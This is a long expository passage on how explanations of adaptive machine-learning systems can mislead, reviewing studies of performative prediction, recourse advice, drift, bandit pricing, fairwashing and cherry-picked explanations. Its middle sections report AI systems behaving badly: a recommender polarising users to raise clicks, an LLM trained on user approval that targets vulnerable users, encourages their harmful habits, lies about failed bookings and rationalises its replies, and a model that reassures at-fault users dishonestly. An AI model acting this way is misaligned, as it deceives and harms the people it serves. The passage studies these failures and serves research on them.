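The optimal model has θ = ⅓. It predicts repayment rates of 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its error is only 0.183, even though it exaggerates the difference between the groups. The exaggeration widens the gap in the interest rates the lender charges, which makes strong borrowers more likely to repay and weak borrowers more likely to default. Individual outcomes therefore become easier to predict, but the weak group is worse off.

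Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split performative risk into two parts to separate these effects. If φ is the current model and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, and reducing it is *learning*. The term in brackets is the change in error from moving people to a new distribution, and reducing it is *steering*. If the lender moves from the stable model to the optimal one, the first term is 0.194, above the current error of 0.1875. Steering then lowers the error by 0.011, to about 0.183.

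A lender that only retrains on past data would never find the exaggerated model, and would drift back to θ = 0.25 if it started with that model. A lender that releases different models and keeps the one with the lowest error after release could find it. Both lenders could truthfully tell a regulator that they train their models to minimise prediction error. A useful learning explanation therefore has to state whether the company scores a candidate model on existing data or on what happens after people respond to it.

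An overseer can't settle the matter from existing data either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. Anyone can check whether a model is stable by training a competitor on current data and seeing whether it does better. But those data generally don't show how people would have behaved under a different model. How far a platform can steer people, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call its performative power, has to be measured separately.

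### Calibrated and uninformative

An overseer might try to avoid these difficulties by checking whether predictions come true. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for instance, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be reliable, because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered that a forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. The 20% tip is an example of such a forecast.

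Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions however people respond to them, even if a small change in a prediction causes an abrupt change in response. This holds as long as the predictions affect outcomes and not the features the system already has on record. The predictions can be calibrated within any number of subgroups as well as overall.

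He also proves that such predictions can be worthless. In his example, the predictor knows nothing that distinguishes one person from another. If it gives someone a chance *p* of 50% or less, the event happens with probability *p* plus one percentage point. If it gives a higher chance, the probability is *p* minus one point. A school predicting graduation under this rule could never give a pupil exactly the right probability, but it could tell half its pupils 50% and the other half slightly over 50%. About half of all the pupils would then graduate, so the predictions would pass any calibration test that treats nearly equal predictions alike.

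Yet the predictions explain none of the variation in who graduates. Their average squared error is 0.25, the worst that any prediction could achieve here. The error would have been 0.01 if the school had told every pupil that they were certain to graduate, because 99% would then have graduated. It would also have been 0.01 if the school had told every pupil that they were certain to fail, because 99% would then have failed. Both forecasts would therefore score better on accuracy than the calibrated one, and they would score the same as each other, even though nearly everyone would graduate under the first and nearly everyone would fail under the second.

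Perdomo designed this response as an illustration, and few real ones would be so extreme. But it shows that evidence of calibrated predictions, however strong, can't establish whether a company steered people towards a good outcome or a bad one.

### Advice that cancels itself

Explanations can set off the same process when they include advice on what to change. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study what happens to recourse once many rejected applicants follow the advice and the company retrains its model on the results.

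The main example is a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a busy page on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company could therefore advise a rejected applicant to take a master's degree or to post code more regularly. Studying for the degree causes people to be better qualified because it teaches them software engineering. A busy GitHub page is an effect of being a keen programmer. Applicants can fake one with tools that post something every day, without getting any better at programming.

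Suppose 80 of 100 applicants with busy GitHub pages are qualified, but only 40 of 200 with quiet pages are. The company invites anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50% according to its model, so it invites the applicants with busy pages. It advises the other 200 to post more, and they all install a tool that posts for them. Now all 300 applicants have busy pages, but only 120 of them, or 40%, are qualified. Once the model is retrained, the company rejects all 300, including the 80 qualified programmers it used to invite.

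If only 50 people had followed the advice, 60% of applicants with busy pages would still have been qualified, and the company would have kept inviting them. The advice works if up to 100 people follow it, but fails for everyone if more do. When the company first gave the advice, each applicant could have checked it against the model and found it correct.

König and colleagues call a recourse method *performatively valid* if the retrained model still accepts every set of features that the original model would accept, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that the two models make the same predictions from those features if and only if knowing that someone acted on advice doesn't help to predict whether they are qualified. With the GitHub advice, knowing this helps a great deal, because a busy page is much weaker evidence that its owner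 is qualified if the owner made it busy by following the advice.

Advice about causes is safer, but it can still go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, half of the applicants have a degree. All the degree holders have active GitHub pages, and 55% of them are qualified. Applicants without a degree have active pages only if they are qualified. The model therefore rejects people with neither, and they are advised to get a degree. The degree helps some of them, but they tend to be weak in a trait that the data doesn't record, and only 18% end up qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of everyone with a degree and an active page falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with those features.

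König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice confined to causes remains valid. One is that the unrecorded influences change before people reapply, as a patient's mood might between two examinations. The other is that these influences combine with the recorded features in a regular way, such as by addition, so that an applicant's features are as informative about the influences after the advice as before.

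The paper compares three methods of giving advice:

- **Counterfactual explanations** look for the smallest change in features that the current model would accept.
- **Causal recourse** looks for the cheapest action that would lead the model to accept, and allows for one change bringing about others.
- **Improvement-focused recourse** looks for the cheapest action that would probably make the applicant qualified.

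The researchers tested them in five artificial settings and one fitted to real college admissions data. They let rejected applicants follow the advice, retrained the model with these applicants as a third of the data, and compared acceptance rates under the old and new models. The table gives the fall in acceptance rate in percentage points. Causal recourse has two figures because one version estimates an action's effect on the individual and the other uses averages for similar people.

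| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, hidden influences added | 94 | 93 / 90 | 0 |
| Linear, hidden influences multiplied | 85 | 85 / 85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, hidden influences added | 88 | 87 / 87 | 0 |
| Non-linear, hidden influences multiplied | 1 | 16 / 1 | 0 |
| Cubic | 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 |
| College admissions | 81 | 81 / 79 | 0 |

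The fourth row shows that advice about effects doesn't always stop working once people follow it. In that setting, following a counterfactual explanation lowered the probability that someone with the new features was qualified. The drop averaged 16 points and was rarely enough to change the decision.

The experiments probably exaggerate how often the problem would occur. The researchers made effects easier to change than causes so that the first two methods would recommend changing effects. Every rejected applicant in the sample followed the advice. Improvement-focused recourse also used accurate information about what causes what, which a real employer would seldom have. The results still raise a problem for counterfactual explanations, which a company can produce without knowing anything about causes.

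### Explanations under ordinary drift

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as when a hospital's patients grow older. Fybish and Susnjak call these changes exogenous, as opposed to changes the model causes. Two papers from 2026 measure how explanations hold up when no one acts on them.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a public dataset of card transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods. In each later period, between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution, but he found no sign that their relationship to fraud had changed.

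Each explanation ranked the features that contributed most to a transaction's score. To test whether the original detector's explanations still applied to a retrained one, Ozechi replaced the five features they ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the new detector's score changed. The change was 72% to 77% as large as when he chose the five features using the new detector's own explanations. Replacing five random features changed the score only about a fifteenth as much as replacing those chosen using the old explanations. The old explanations were therefore less accurate than fresh ones, but the gap didn't widen over the four periods.

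The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method. The fresh explanations are also a low standard for comparison, because replacing their top five features, out of 376, changed the score by only about 4%.

Counterfactual explanations can become outdated much faster. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) generated artificial data in which the boundary between two classes gradually moved, and updated a model as the data arrived. The initial counterfactuals came from a method designed to make them robust to changes in the model. In one dataset, where the boundary rotated, only 29% of the counterfactuals still gave the stated result with a simple linear model after 2,000 new data points. In another dataset about 75% did, and in a third, with milder drift, they all did.

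The paper also proposes a way to repair old counterfactuals. Every ten data points, the method checks whether the current model still accepts each one with reasonable confidence. If not, it moves the counterfactual a small step towards recent examples that the model accepts, while pulling it back towards the person's original features so the advice doesn't become too demanding. With repairs, between 95% and 100% of the counterfactuals were valid at the end.

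The repaired advice requires people to make larger changes. On the rotating boundary with the linear model, the average change was about twice as large as in new counterfactuals chosen only for closeness. Repair also helps only people who can still alter their plans. An applicant halfway through a master's degree gains little from updated advice to do something else. Because nobody in the artificial data acts on the advice, the experiment can't show whether repaired advice would become invalid once people followed it, as König and colleagues describe.

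### Models trained to explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers on request, so their explanations might change along with the system. Developers can train a model to explain itself using examples of its behaviour, but the training may change that behaviour and leave the examples out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model's explanations would then describe its old or new behaviour.

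In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded whether removing the hint changed the answer, and trained the model to predict this. In other tasks, it had to predict whether its moral judgement of a story would change if the story were no longer told in the first person, or whether it would still refuse a request if the user had a different role. All the training explanations described the original model. A second part of the training was meant to keep the model's answers from drifting too far, but they still changed somewhat.

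The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the original behaviour. Where the two behaviours differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The researchers also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. The resulting changes in the model's answers correlated closely (0.89) with the changes in its explanations, which suggests that similar internal processes produce both.

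The explanations also covered behaviour the model had learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without giving any explanations. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time for these questions and 79.8% of the time for new nonsense questions.

The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped discouraging drift. In a separate test on the hint questions, they controlled what share of the training explanations matched the model's behaviour at the time. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, and explanations became poor at 60% or below. The tasks are narrow, since each explanation only predicts what would happen without one cue. The new behaviour developed during the explanation training, so the experiments don't show that a model's explanations would keep up with changes made months later.

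### Which explanations last

These studies measure different things, and none followed real people through a retraining of the system. Comparing them still helps identify what makes an explanation become less reliable over time.

The difference arises partly because Ozechi's explanations list important features, and such a list can stay roughly right when the boundary between acceptance and rejection moves. A counterfactual explanation is a claim that a specific change will bring a specific result. It usually gives the smallest change that works, so people who make that change end up just inside the boundary, where a slight shift can exclude them.

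An overseer who wants to know whether an old explanation still holds should check whether the features still predict the outcome in the same way, not just whether the data have changed. The cause of the change is a less reliable guide. In Kostrzewa and colleagues' data, most of the advice became invalid when the boundary rotated, even though nobody had acted on it. In that rotating dataset and in the GitHub example, the same features came to indicate something different. In Ozechi's data, most features shifted, but a given set of features was about as likely to indicate fraud as before.

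People who act on an explanation can change the rule more than ordinary drift does, because they all move in the same direction. Drift may not affect the features that the advice recommends, but everyone who follows the advice acquires them. If those changes don't make people better qualified, data on the people who made them will increasingly count against the advice. An overseer can anticipate this before the company publishes the advice by asking whether each recommended change would make a person better qualified and how many people are likely to make it.

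How strongly people respond to the suggested tip matters most for a rule explanation. If each percentage point in the suggested tip had raised the average tip by only a tenth of a point, retraining would have ended at 11.1%, and a customer relying on the first month's explanation would have been wrong by about 33 cents on a $30 fare.

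## How a system learns to treat each person differently

The tipping app retrained on everyone's tips together, so every customer saw the same suggestion. Suppose it instead suggested to each customer whatever that customer gave on average last month. Without a suggestion, one customer would tip 5%, another 10% and a third 15%, and each percentage point suggested still adds half a point to the tip. Their suggestions settle at 10%, 20% and 30%. The app applies the same rule to all three, and the average suggestion is still 20%.

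The app's policy is now π(*s*, *h*) instead of π(*s*), where *s* is the situation and *h* is the customer's history. The function π is the same for everybody, but two people in the same situation can get different treatment if their histories differ. The developers don't have to write a rule for each person or retrain the system, because each new entry in *h* can change what a fixed function returns. An auditor who compared the software in January and June would find identical code, even though the first customer's suggestion had nearly doubled in between.

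The rule explanation "We suggest your own average tip from last month" is true and complete, and a customer can use it to predict her next suggestion because her history is short and she remembers it. If the system instead uses records she never sees, or its own estimates based on them, the rule explanation can be just as true without letting her predict how the system will treat her.

### Trying offers and keeping what works

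Such estimates often come from a method for solving a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. The system chooses one of several options and learns the result of only that option. If a platform offers a driver $12 and she refuses, it doesn't find out whether she would have taken $14. In a *contextual* bandit, the system also bases its choice on what it knows about the person and the situation.

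Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe a simple bandit method for a website that sells advertising space to the same buyer again and again. Adapted to a platform that pays a driver, it has four steps:

1. The platform tries each of several offers on the driver a set number of times.
2. It records how often she accepts each one.
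3. It multiplies each acceptance rate by the profit from an accepted trip.
4. It makes the offer with the best result for the rest of the phase, then begins a new phase twice as long.

Say that a trip is worth $16 to the platform, which tries three offers ten times each on two drivers.

| Offer | Profit if accepted | First driver accepts | Average profit | Second driver accepts | Average profit |
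|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6 | 8 of 10 | $4.80 | 1 of 10 | $0.60 |
| $12 | $4 | 9 of 10 | $3.60 | 4 of 10 | $1.60 |
| $14 | $2 | 10 of 10 | $2.00 | 9 of 10 | $1.80 |

The first driver now gets $10 a trip and the second gets $14. Both could read an accurate account of the four steps and still not know which rate was theirs, because neither knows the platform's counts or which trips were trials.

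Two drivers with the same habits can also end up on different rates by luck. If both accept $10 on 40% of trips and $12 on 60%, each offer earns the platform $2.40 on average. Ten trials are too few to show that the offers are equally good, so each driver's rate becomes whichever offer did better in those trials. A difference in pay is therefore weak evidence that two drivers really differ.

This method starts from nothing with each person. A contextual bandit can start from what other people did. For instance, if 60% of drivers in a city accept $12, the system might treat that figure as though it came from ten earlier offers to the new driver. Its estimate of her acceptance rate is then

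(6 + *a*) / (10 + *n*)

where *n* is the number of times it has offered her $12 and *a* is the number of times she accepted. The estimate begins at 60%. Ten refusals bring it down to 30%, while ten acceptances raise it to 80%. Strangers determine her first offers, but after 90 offers her own record has nine times their weight.

### Why a driver might refuse good pay

A worker's *reservation wage* is the lowest pay for which she will take a job. In the steps above, the driver simply accepts offers that are worth her while and refuses the rest. Amin and colleagues call a buyer who behaves this way truthful, and point out that a seller using a good bandit method ends up charging her nearly the full value of what she buys. Similarly, a driver would end up with pay barely above her reservation wage. A buyer who knows the method can do much better by refusing reasonable prices early on, which teaches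 the seller that only low prices work.

Economists had analysed this conflict decades earlier. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), Hart and Tirole studied a seller and a buyer who trade repeatedly, where the seller may be unable to promise not to exploit what past trades revealed. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, published in *Econometrica* in 1988), Laffont and Tirole studied a regulator that pays a firm without knowing how efficient it is. They analysed the *ratchet effect*, in which someone who performs well now faces tougher terms later and so has a reason to hide how well they can perform. Factory workers on piece rates have long suspected that management will cut the rate if they work faster.

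A two-trip version of Hart and Tirole's model, with a driver in place of the buyer, shows how this works. Half the drivers have a reservation wage of $10 and the other half $14. The platform can't tell them apart at first. A trip is worth $16 to the platform, and both sides count money from the second trip at half its value. A driver who is indifferent accepts.

It is easiest to start with the second trip. By then nobody has any reason to bluff, so a platform that knows a driver's reservation wage offers exactly that. Suppose it takes acceptance of the first offer as a sign of a $10 driver, and refusal as a sign of a $14 driver. A $10 driver who accepts the first offer, *w*, gains *w* − 10 now and nothing later. If she refuses, the platform offers her $14 on the second trip. That is $4 more than she needs, and worth $2 to her today. She therefore accepts only if

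*w* − 10 ≥ ½ × (14 − 10), or *w* ≥ 12

The platform first offers $12. The $10 drivers accept and get $10 on the second trip, while the $14 drivers refuse and get $14 on the second trip. The platform's expected profit per driver is ½ × (4 + ½ × 6) from the first group plus ½ × (½ × 2) from the second, or $4. Offering everyone $14 first and $10 afterwards would earn only $3.50. Any first offer below $12 would earn at most $3, because $10 drivers would refuse it often enough to make it hard for the platform to tell from a refusal which type of driver it faces.

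A driver who ignored the future would already accept $10. The table compares the outcomes when all drivers ignore the future, when they all look ahead, and when the platform keeps no record of individuals.

| | First offer | Second offer | Platform's profit | Gain to a $10 driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept, drivers ignore the future | $10 | $10 or $14 | $5.00 | $0 |
| No individual records | $10 | $10 | $4.50 | $0 |
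| Records kept, drivers look ahead | $12 | $10 or $14 | $4.00 | $2 |

The platform does best when drivers don't think about what it is learning about them. Once they do, it would earn more if it could credibly promise to forget what it has learned. Similarly, in Liang's lecture notes on *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a seller who can't recognise buyers earns as much as one who can commit to future prices.

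In this example, personalisation doesn't lower anyone's pay, because a platform without records would offer $10 anyway. It can lower pay if a trip is worth $19. A platform without records would then pay everyone $14, because a certain profit of $5 is better than an even chance of $9. If it has records and drivers ignore the future, it earns more by starting at $10, and the $10 drivers get $4 less for each trip. If drivers look ahead, it would have to start at $12 to tell them apart. That would earn it $7, less than the $7.50 from paying everyone $14 on both trips, so it would pay everyone $14.

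Knowing today's rate doesn't help a driver with this choice. If a $10 driver sees an offer of $11 and knows only the rate, she should accept and gain $1. If she also knows that a refusal will raise her next offer to $14, she should refuse, because refusing is worth $2 to her. A learning explanation would give her this information, but the platform has a financial reason to withhold it. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its whole algorithm in advance. They prove that, whatever algorithm the seller chooses, it loses more to bluffing the more the buyer cares about the future.

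A $10 driver gains more by refusing a low offer when more trips remain. With two further trips, the gain is 4 × (½ + ¼), or $3, so the first offer must be $13. If each trip counts for 0.6 as much as the one before, instead of half, then with three further trips the first offer must be about $14.70. The $14 drivers would accept that too, so the platform would learn nothing from it. Hart and Tirole prove that when each period counts for more than half as much as the one before and the relationship is long, the seller charges every buyer the lower price until near the end. For drivers, the equivalent is paying everyone $14 until the last few trips.

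Laffont and Tirole get an even stronger result by allowing a continuous range of abilities. Any firm could then imitate one that is very slightly less efficient, which costs it almost nothing in the first period and earns it better terms later. No first-period contract can therefore sort all the firms by ability.

### Do people look ahead?

These protections depend on people working out what they reveal by accepting. *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) tested this with students at the University of St. Gallen. In the version closest to repeated pay offers, a seller rented an item to the same buyer for up to ten rounds and could change the price each round. The item was worth either 50 or 100 points a round to the buyer, and only the buyer knew which. In theory, the seller should ask for 50 until the last round, because a buyer who values the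 item at 100 would refuse anything higher.

These high-value buyers refused every price above 50 throughout the first nine rounds in only 39% of relationships. Those who did gained 380 points on average, and the others gained 214. Part of that gap may reflect luck, since a buyer whose seller never asked for more than 50 also counts as having held out. In 90% of relationships, the sellers kept or raised their price after a buyer accepted more than 50. Many people therefore gave away information that a seller was ready to use, even in a simple game with rules they all knew, and the problem is harder for a driver facing an undisclosed algorithm.

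People change how they use a system when they're told what it learns from. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with a custom music player. Participants who heard that its algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked them 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of the participants said they already adjusted their behavior in this way in daily life, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't see too much of it.

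This makes personal records harder for an overseer to interpret. A refusal might mean that the pay is too low or that the driver is bargaining. Researchers have looked for a link between refusals and pay in Uber's data, but even a clear link wouldn't show which of these the platform was responding to.

### From estimating people to changing them

The platform in the ratchet model only estimates a driver's reservation wage, which stays fixed. Other systems can earn more by changing the person. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a recommender that showed 30 political articles in a row to one of five users and received a reward for each click. They programmed the users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after being shown one from the opposing side.

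The recommender learned a single policy for all five users. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing left-wing and centrist articles to identify them. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, because this made them more likely to click left-wing articles later. It polarised every user except the centrist. The simulation can't show how common this behaviour is, because the researchers designed it to make the behaviour possible. But nobody programmed the recommender to profile users and then influence them.

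A language model can influence someone in more ways than a choice of three news sources can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, another language model played the users and rated Llama's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more replies like the top-rated sixteenth and fewer like the lowest-rated sixteenth.

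In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Some users were exploitable, meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, and the rest did not. The model could see a short profile of each user, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. If the model can tell the groups apart, mistreating the 2% raises its reward from them without lowering its reward from the other 98%.

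In further tests, half of the users were exploitable, and the model needed little information to identify them. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target exploitable users faster than when their profiles described them as gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could learn about a user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. In that 20%, it had mistaken the user for an exploitable one.

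The colour test shows that an accurate explanation of a decision can mislead. "You would have received different advice if your favourite colour were blue" would be true, but it sounds like a random fault. To understand it, an overseer would have to know that the developers trained the model on approval and that, in the training data, users who liked red approved of bad advice.

The model's own explanations would have been less reliable. When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. When they asked for its reasons afterwards, it usually rationalised the replies as harmless.

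Two standard precautions gave mixed results. Adding general safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a ticket-booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as before training, since averages can hide harm to a few users.

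All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where harmful replies could win approval. They found harmful behaviour in larger models too, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, when every user was exploitable. The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeting, but not how often it happens with real users.

### When the model can't tell who is who

Many systems have no profile of what a user wants to hear. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give emotional support to simulated users, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50% and hid each user's goal from the model.

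The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers measured how often the model told posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming anything they had done wrong. Two AI judges labelled the replies, and their labels closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 150.

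Before training, the model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left this almost unchanged. The figure rose by 3.1 points according to one judge, and 4.4 according to the other, for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix. The model also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault. It could still distinguish the two groups at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to clear posters in both, like a lender that keeps the same credit scores but lowers its cut-off.

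Asking for honesty didn't measurably help. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, the rise was 11.1 points, compared with 12.7 for posters who made no request. These people received worse advice because of what other people had rewarded during training, so no fact about them would explain it.

A simple calculation suggests why the mix of users matters when their goals are hidden from the model. Suppose undeserved reassurance gains 3 points of reward from a validation-seeker and loses 1 point with anyone else. If a share *q* of users are validation-seekers, reassuring everyone produces a net gain when 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 25%. The loss is probably smaller in some disputes than in others, so as the share of validation-seekers grows, reassuring everyone would produce a net gain in more and more disputes rather than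 in all of them at once. If the model can identify the validation-seekers, it can reassure them and be frank with everyone else, whatever the value of *q*.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the difference by stating each user's goal during training. The model then cleared validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault. It cleared other at-fault posters 5 to 33 percentage points less often than the original model had, depending on the training run and the judge. Williams and colleagues had found the same kind of targeting. The model's verdicts didn't become any more accurate, because it now based them on the user's goal.

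Targeting therefore seems to require a usable clue, but the two papers leave some doubt about what counts as one. In Williams and colleagues' study, a user's favourite colour was enough. In the 2026 experiments, a meaningless tag for each type of user didn't produce targeting, although the researchers tried it in only one run, which was unusual in other ways. Users' opening messages contained some information about their goals, but a classifier using them was right only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also has to try different replies to learn that different users reward different things. During the 2026 training it seldom challenged a user, so it had few chances to learn which users would have welcomed a challenge.

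The evidence for the lowered standard comes mainly from one small model and one family of simulated users. The researchers also compared six publicly released emotional-support models with the models they were built from. Five of the emotional-support models more often cleared at-fault posters who asked for honesty, and Kardia-R1's rate rose from 30% to 64% according to one judge. These models differed from their originals in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

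A developer could truthfully explain how a model learns by saying "we train the model to satisfy its users", whether the model targets a few people or lowers its standard for everyone. To predict which will happen, an overseer would also need to know what the users in training wanted, how many wanted it, and what information the model could obtain about each of them.

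## Why an explanation given to one person is hard to check

Suppose the driver on $10 a trip asks the platform why she gets so little, and it answers that she has accepted most of its $10 offers. She can check that this is true and that it is a plausible reason for a low offer. But she can't tell whether another driver with the same record would also get $10, so she can't rule out that the platform set her pay by her age instead.

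### The bouncer's excuse

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this situation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason because he knows this is illegal. The paper proves that a company can always hide the real reason for a software decision in the same way.

The proof divides what the company knows about a person into legitimate features, *x*ₗ, and forbidden ones, *x*_d. A classifier is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes its decision. A company with a discriminatory classifier *C* can hide it in three steps:

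1. It uses *C* and all the person's features to reach a decision, *y*.
2. It makes up another classifier, *C′*, which uses only legitimate features and gives this person the same decision, so that *C′*(*x*ₗ) = *y*.
3. It sends the person the decision with an accurate explanation of *C′*.

Finding a suitable *C′* is easy because it has to agree with *C* about only one person. With two possible decisions, half of all legitimate classifiers would work. If *C* is a decision tree, the company can delete each question about a forbidden feature and keep the branch that this person took. For example, a club might refuse people in disguise only if they are 60 or over. The club deletes the question about age and tells a 62-year-old that it refused her because of her disguise. She was in disguise and was refused, so nothing she can check conflicts with the explanation.

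Letting in a 49-year-old in the same disguise would reveal the lie. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people with the same legitimate features but different decisions an *incoherent pair*. A discriminatory classifier always has at least one such pair, and a legitimate classifier has none. Testing every combination of features would therefore catch the company, but there are usually far too many to test.

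To see how many tests it might take in practice, the researchers used data on 1,000 German bank customers, with 24 features each. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict which customers were bad credit risks, and treated four features as forbidden. They then took 50 customers the networks hadn't seen and gave each one the forbidden features of the other 49.

| Features swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
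|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

The last column gives the paper's own figures. A simpler calculation, which treats each pair as an independent draw with a 4.25% chance of success, gives about 106 pairs for the last row instead of 160.

Either number of tests is too high for a rejected customer to run, and a company could block anyone who sent that many applications. A regulator with automated access could run 2,555 tests quickly, but they would be useful only if the company answered the regulator the same way it answers customers. Even if the tests found nothing, the regulator wouldn't have proof that the classifier was legitimate.

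### When no two records match

This test requires two people with the same legitimate features, so personalisation undermines it. If a platform sets pay using each driver's history, that history is a legitimate feature, and no two drivers have the same one. When one driver gets $10 and another gets $14, the platform can say the second has refused more offers. That might be the real reason, or the platform might have used their ages. The drivers could compare everything they know and still be unable to tell which.

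Testing an adaptive system with invented people is also harder. An auditor can type a different age into a loan application in a few seconds, but would need months of real trips to build up a driver's history.

Even comparing two drivers with identical records might not show whether the platform lied. An honest platform that uses a bandit method also produces incoherent pairs, because some of its offers are trials. If the two offers came a week apart, the platform might have retrained its system in between. An incoherent pair proves a lie only if the rule is fixed and involves no chance.

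Cryptography could solve part of the problem. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes that a company commit to its model's weights, fixing them without revealing them. With each decision, the company would supply an explanation and a proof that the decision and explanation both came from those weights. Because the recipient could check the proof, the company could no longer make up a new *C′* for each person. But the proof wouldn't show that the model was fair or that the platform's record of a driver was accurate, and an adaptive system would need a new commitment after every update.

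### Choosing among true explanations

A company that doesn't want to risk lying can still choose which true things to say. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, show how it could do this with a simple model that approximates a complicated one. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, takes the complicated model's decisions and searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

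(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model reach different decisions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. β sets how heavily the search penalises unfairness, and λ sets how heavily it penalises long lists of rules. The program produces many lists, and the company can publish whichever suits it. In tests on both census records of income and Florida records of reoffending, the researchers found lists that closely matched a biased model's decisions but were considerably less unfair.

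An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The lender explains it with a simple rule that gives the same decisions, except that it rejects ten of the approved men and accepts ten of the rejected women. The rule approves 50 of each group, so it looks fair. The lender can truthfully say that the rule reproduces 90% of the model's decisions, although the other 10% account for the whole gap between men and women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) mentions one proposed check, comparing how well the rule matches the model's decisions for each group. It would find nothing in this example, because the match is 90% for both.

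Counterfactual explanations give a company even more choice, because many different changes would usually have reversed a decision. In an example from the same paper, a lender tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so it should have given her that explanation instead. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if another available explanation better meets the provider's real criterion.

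A provider can hide this by looking at the possible explanations before it announces a criterion for choosing one. Another of the paper's applicants is a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have accepted a man earning €28,000 in the same job, or a 31-year-old woman earning €26,000 in a permanent job. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so a lender that promises to report the explanation with the fewest changes has to mention gender. But the second is closer by a standard measure of distance, so the lender can avoid mentioning gender by saying that it always reports the closest explanation.

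The researchers tested how easily an auditor could detect this, using census data and a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. The results depended on what the auditor could see:

- **Everything the provider disclosed, including its code and random seeds.** When the provider claimed to choose the closest explanation, ten cases were enough to expose it. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the first ten cases revealed nothing and only 8 of the first 100 gave it away.
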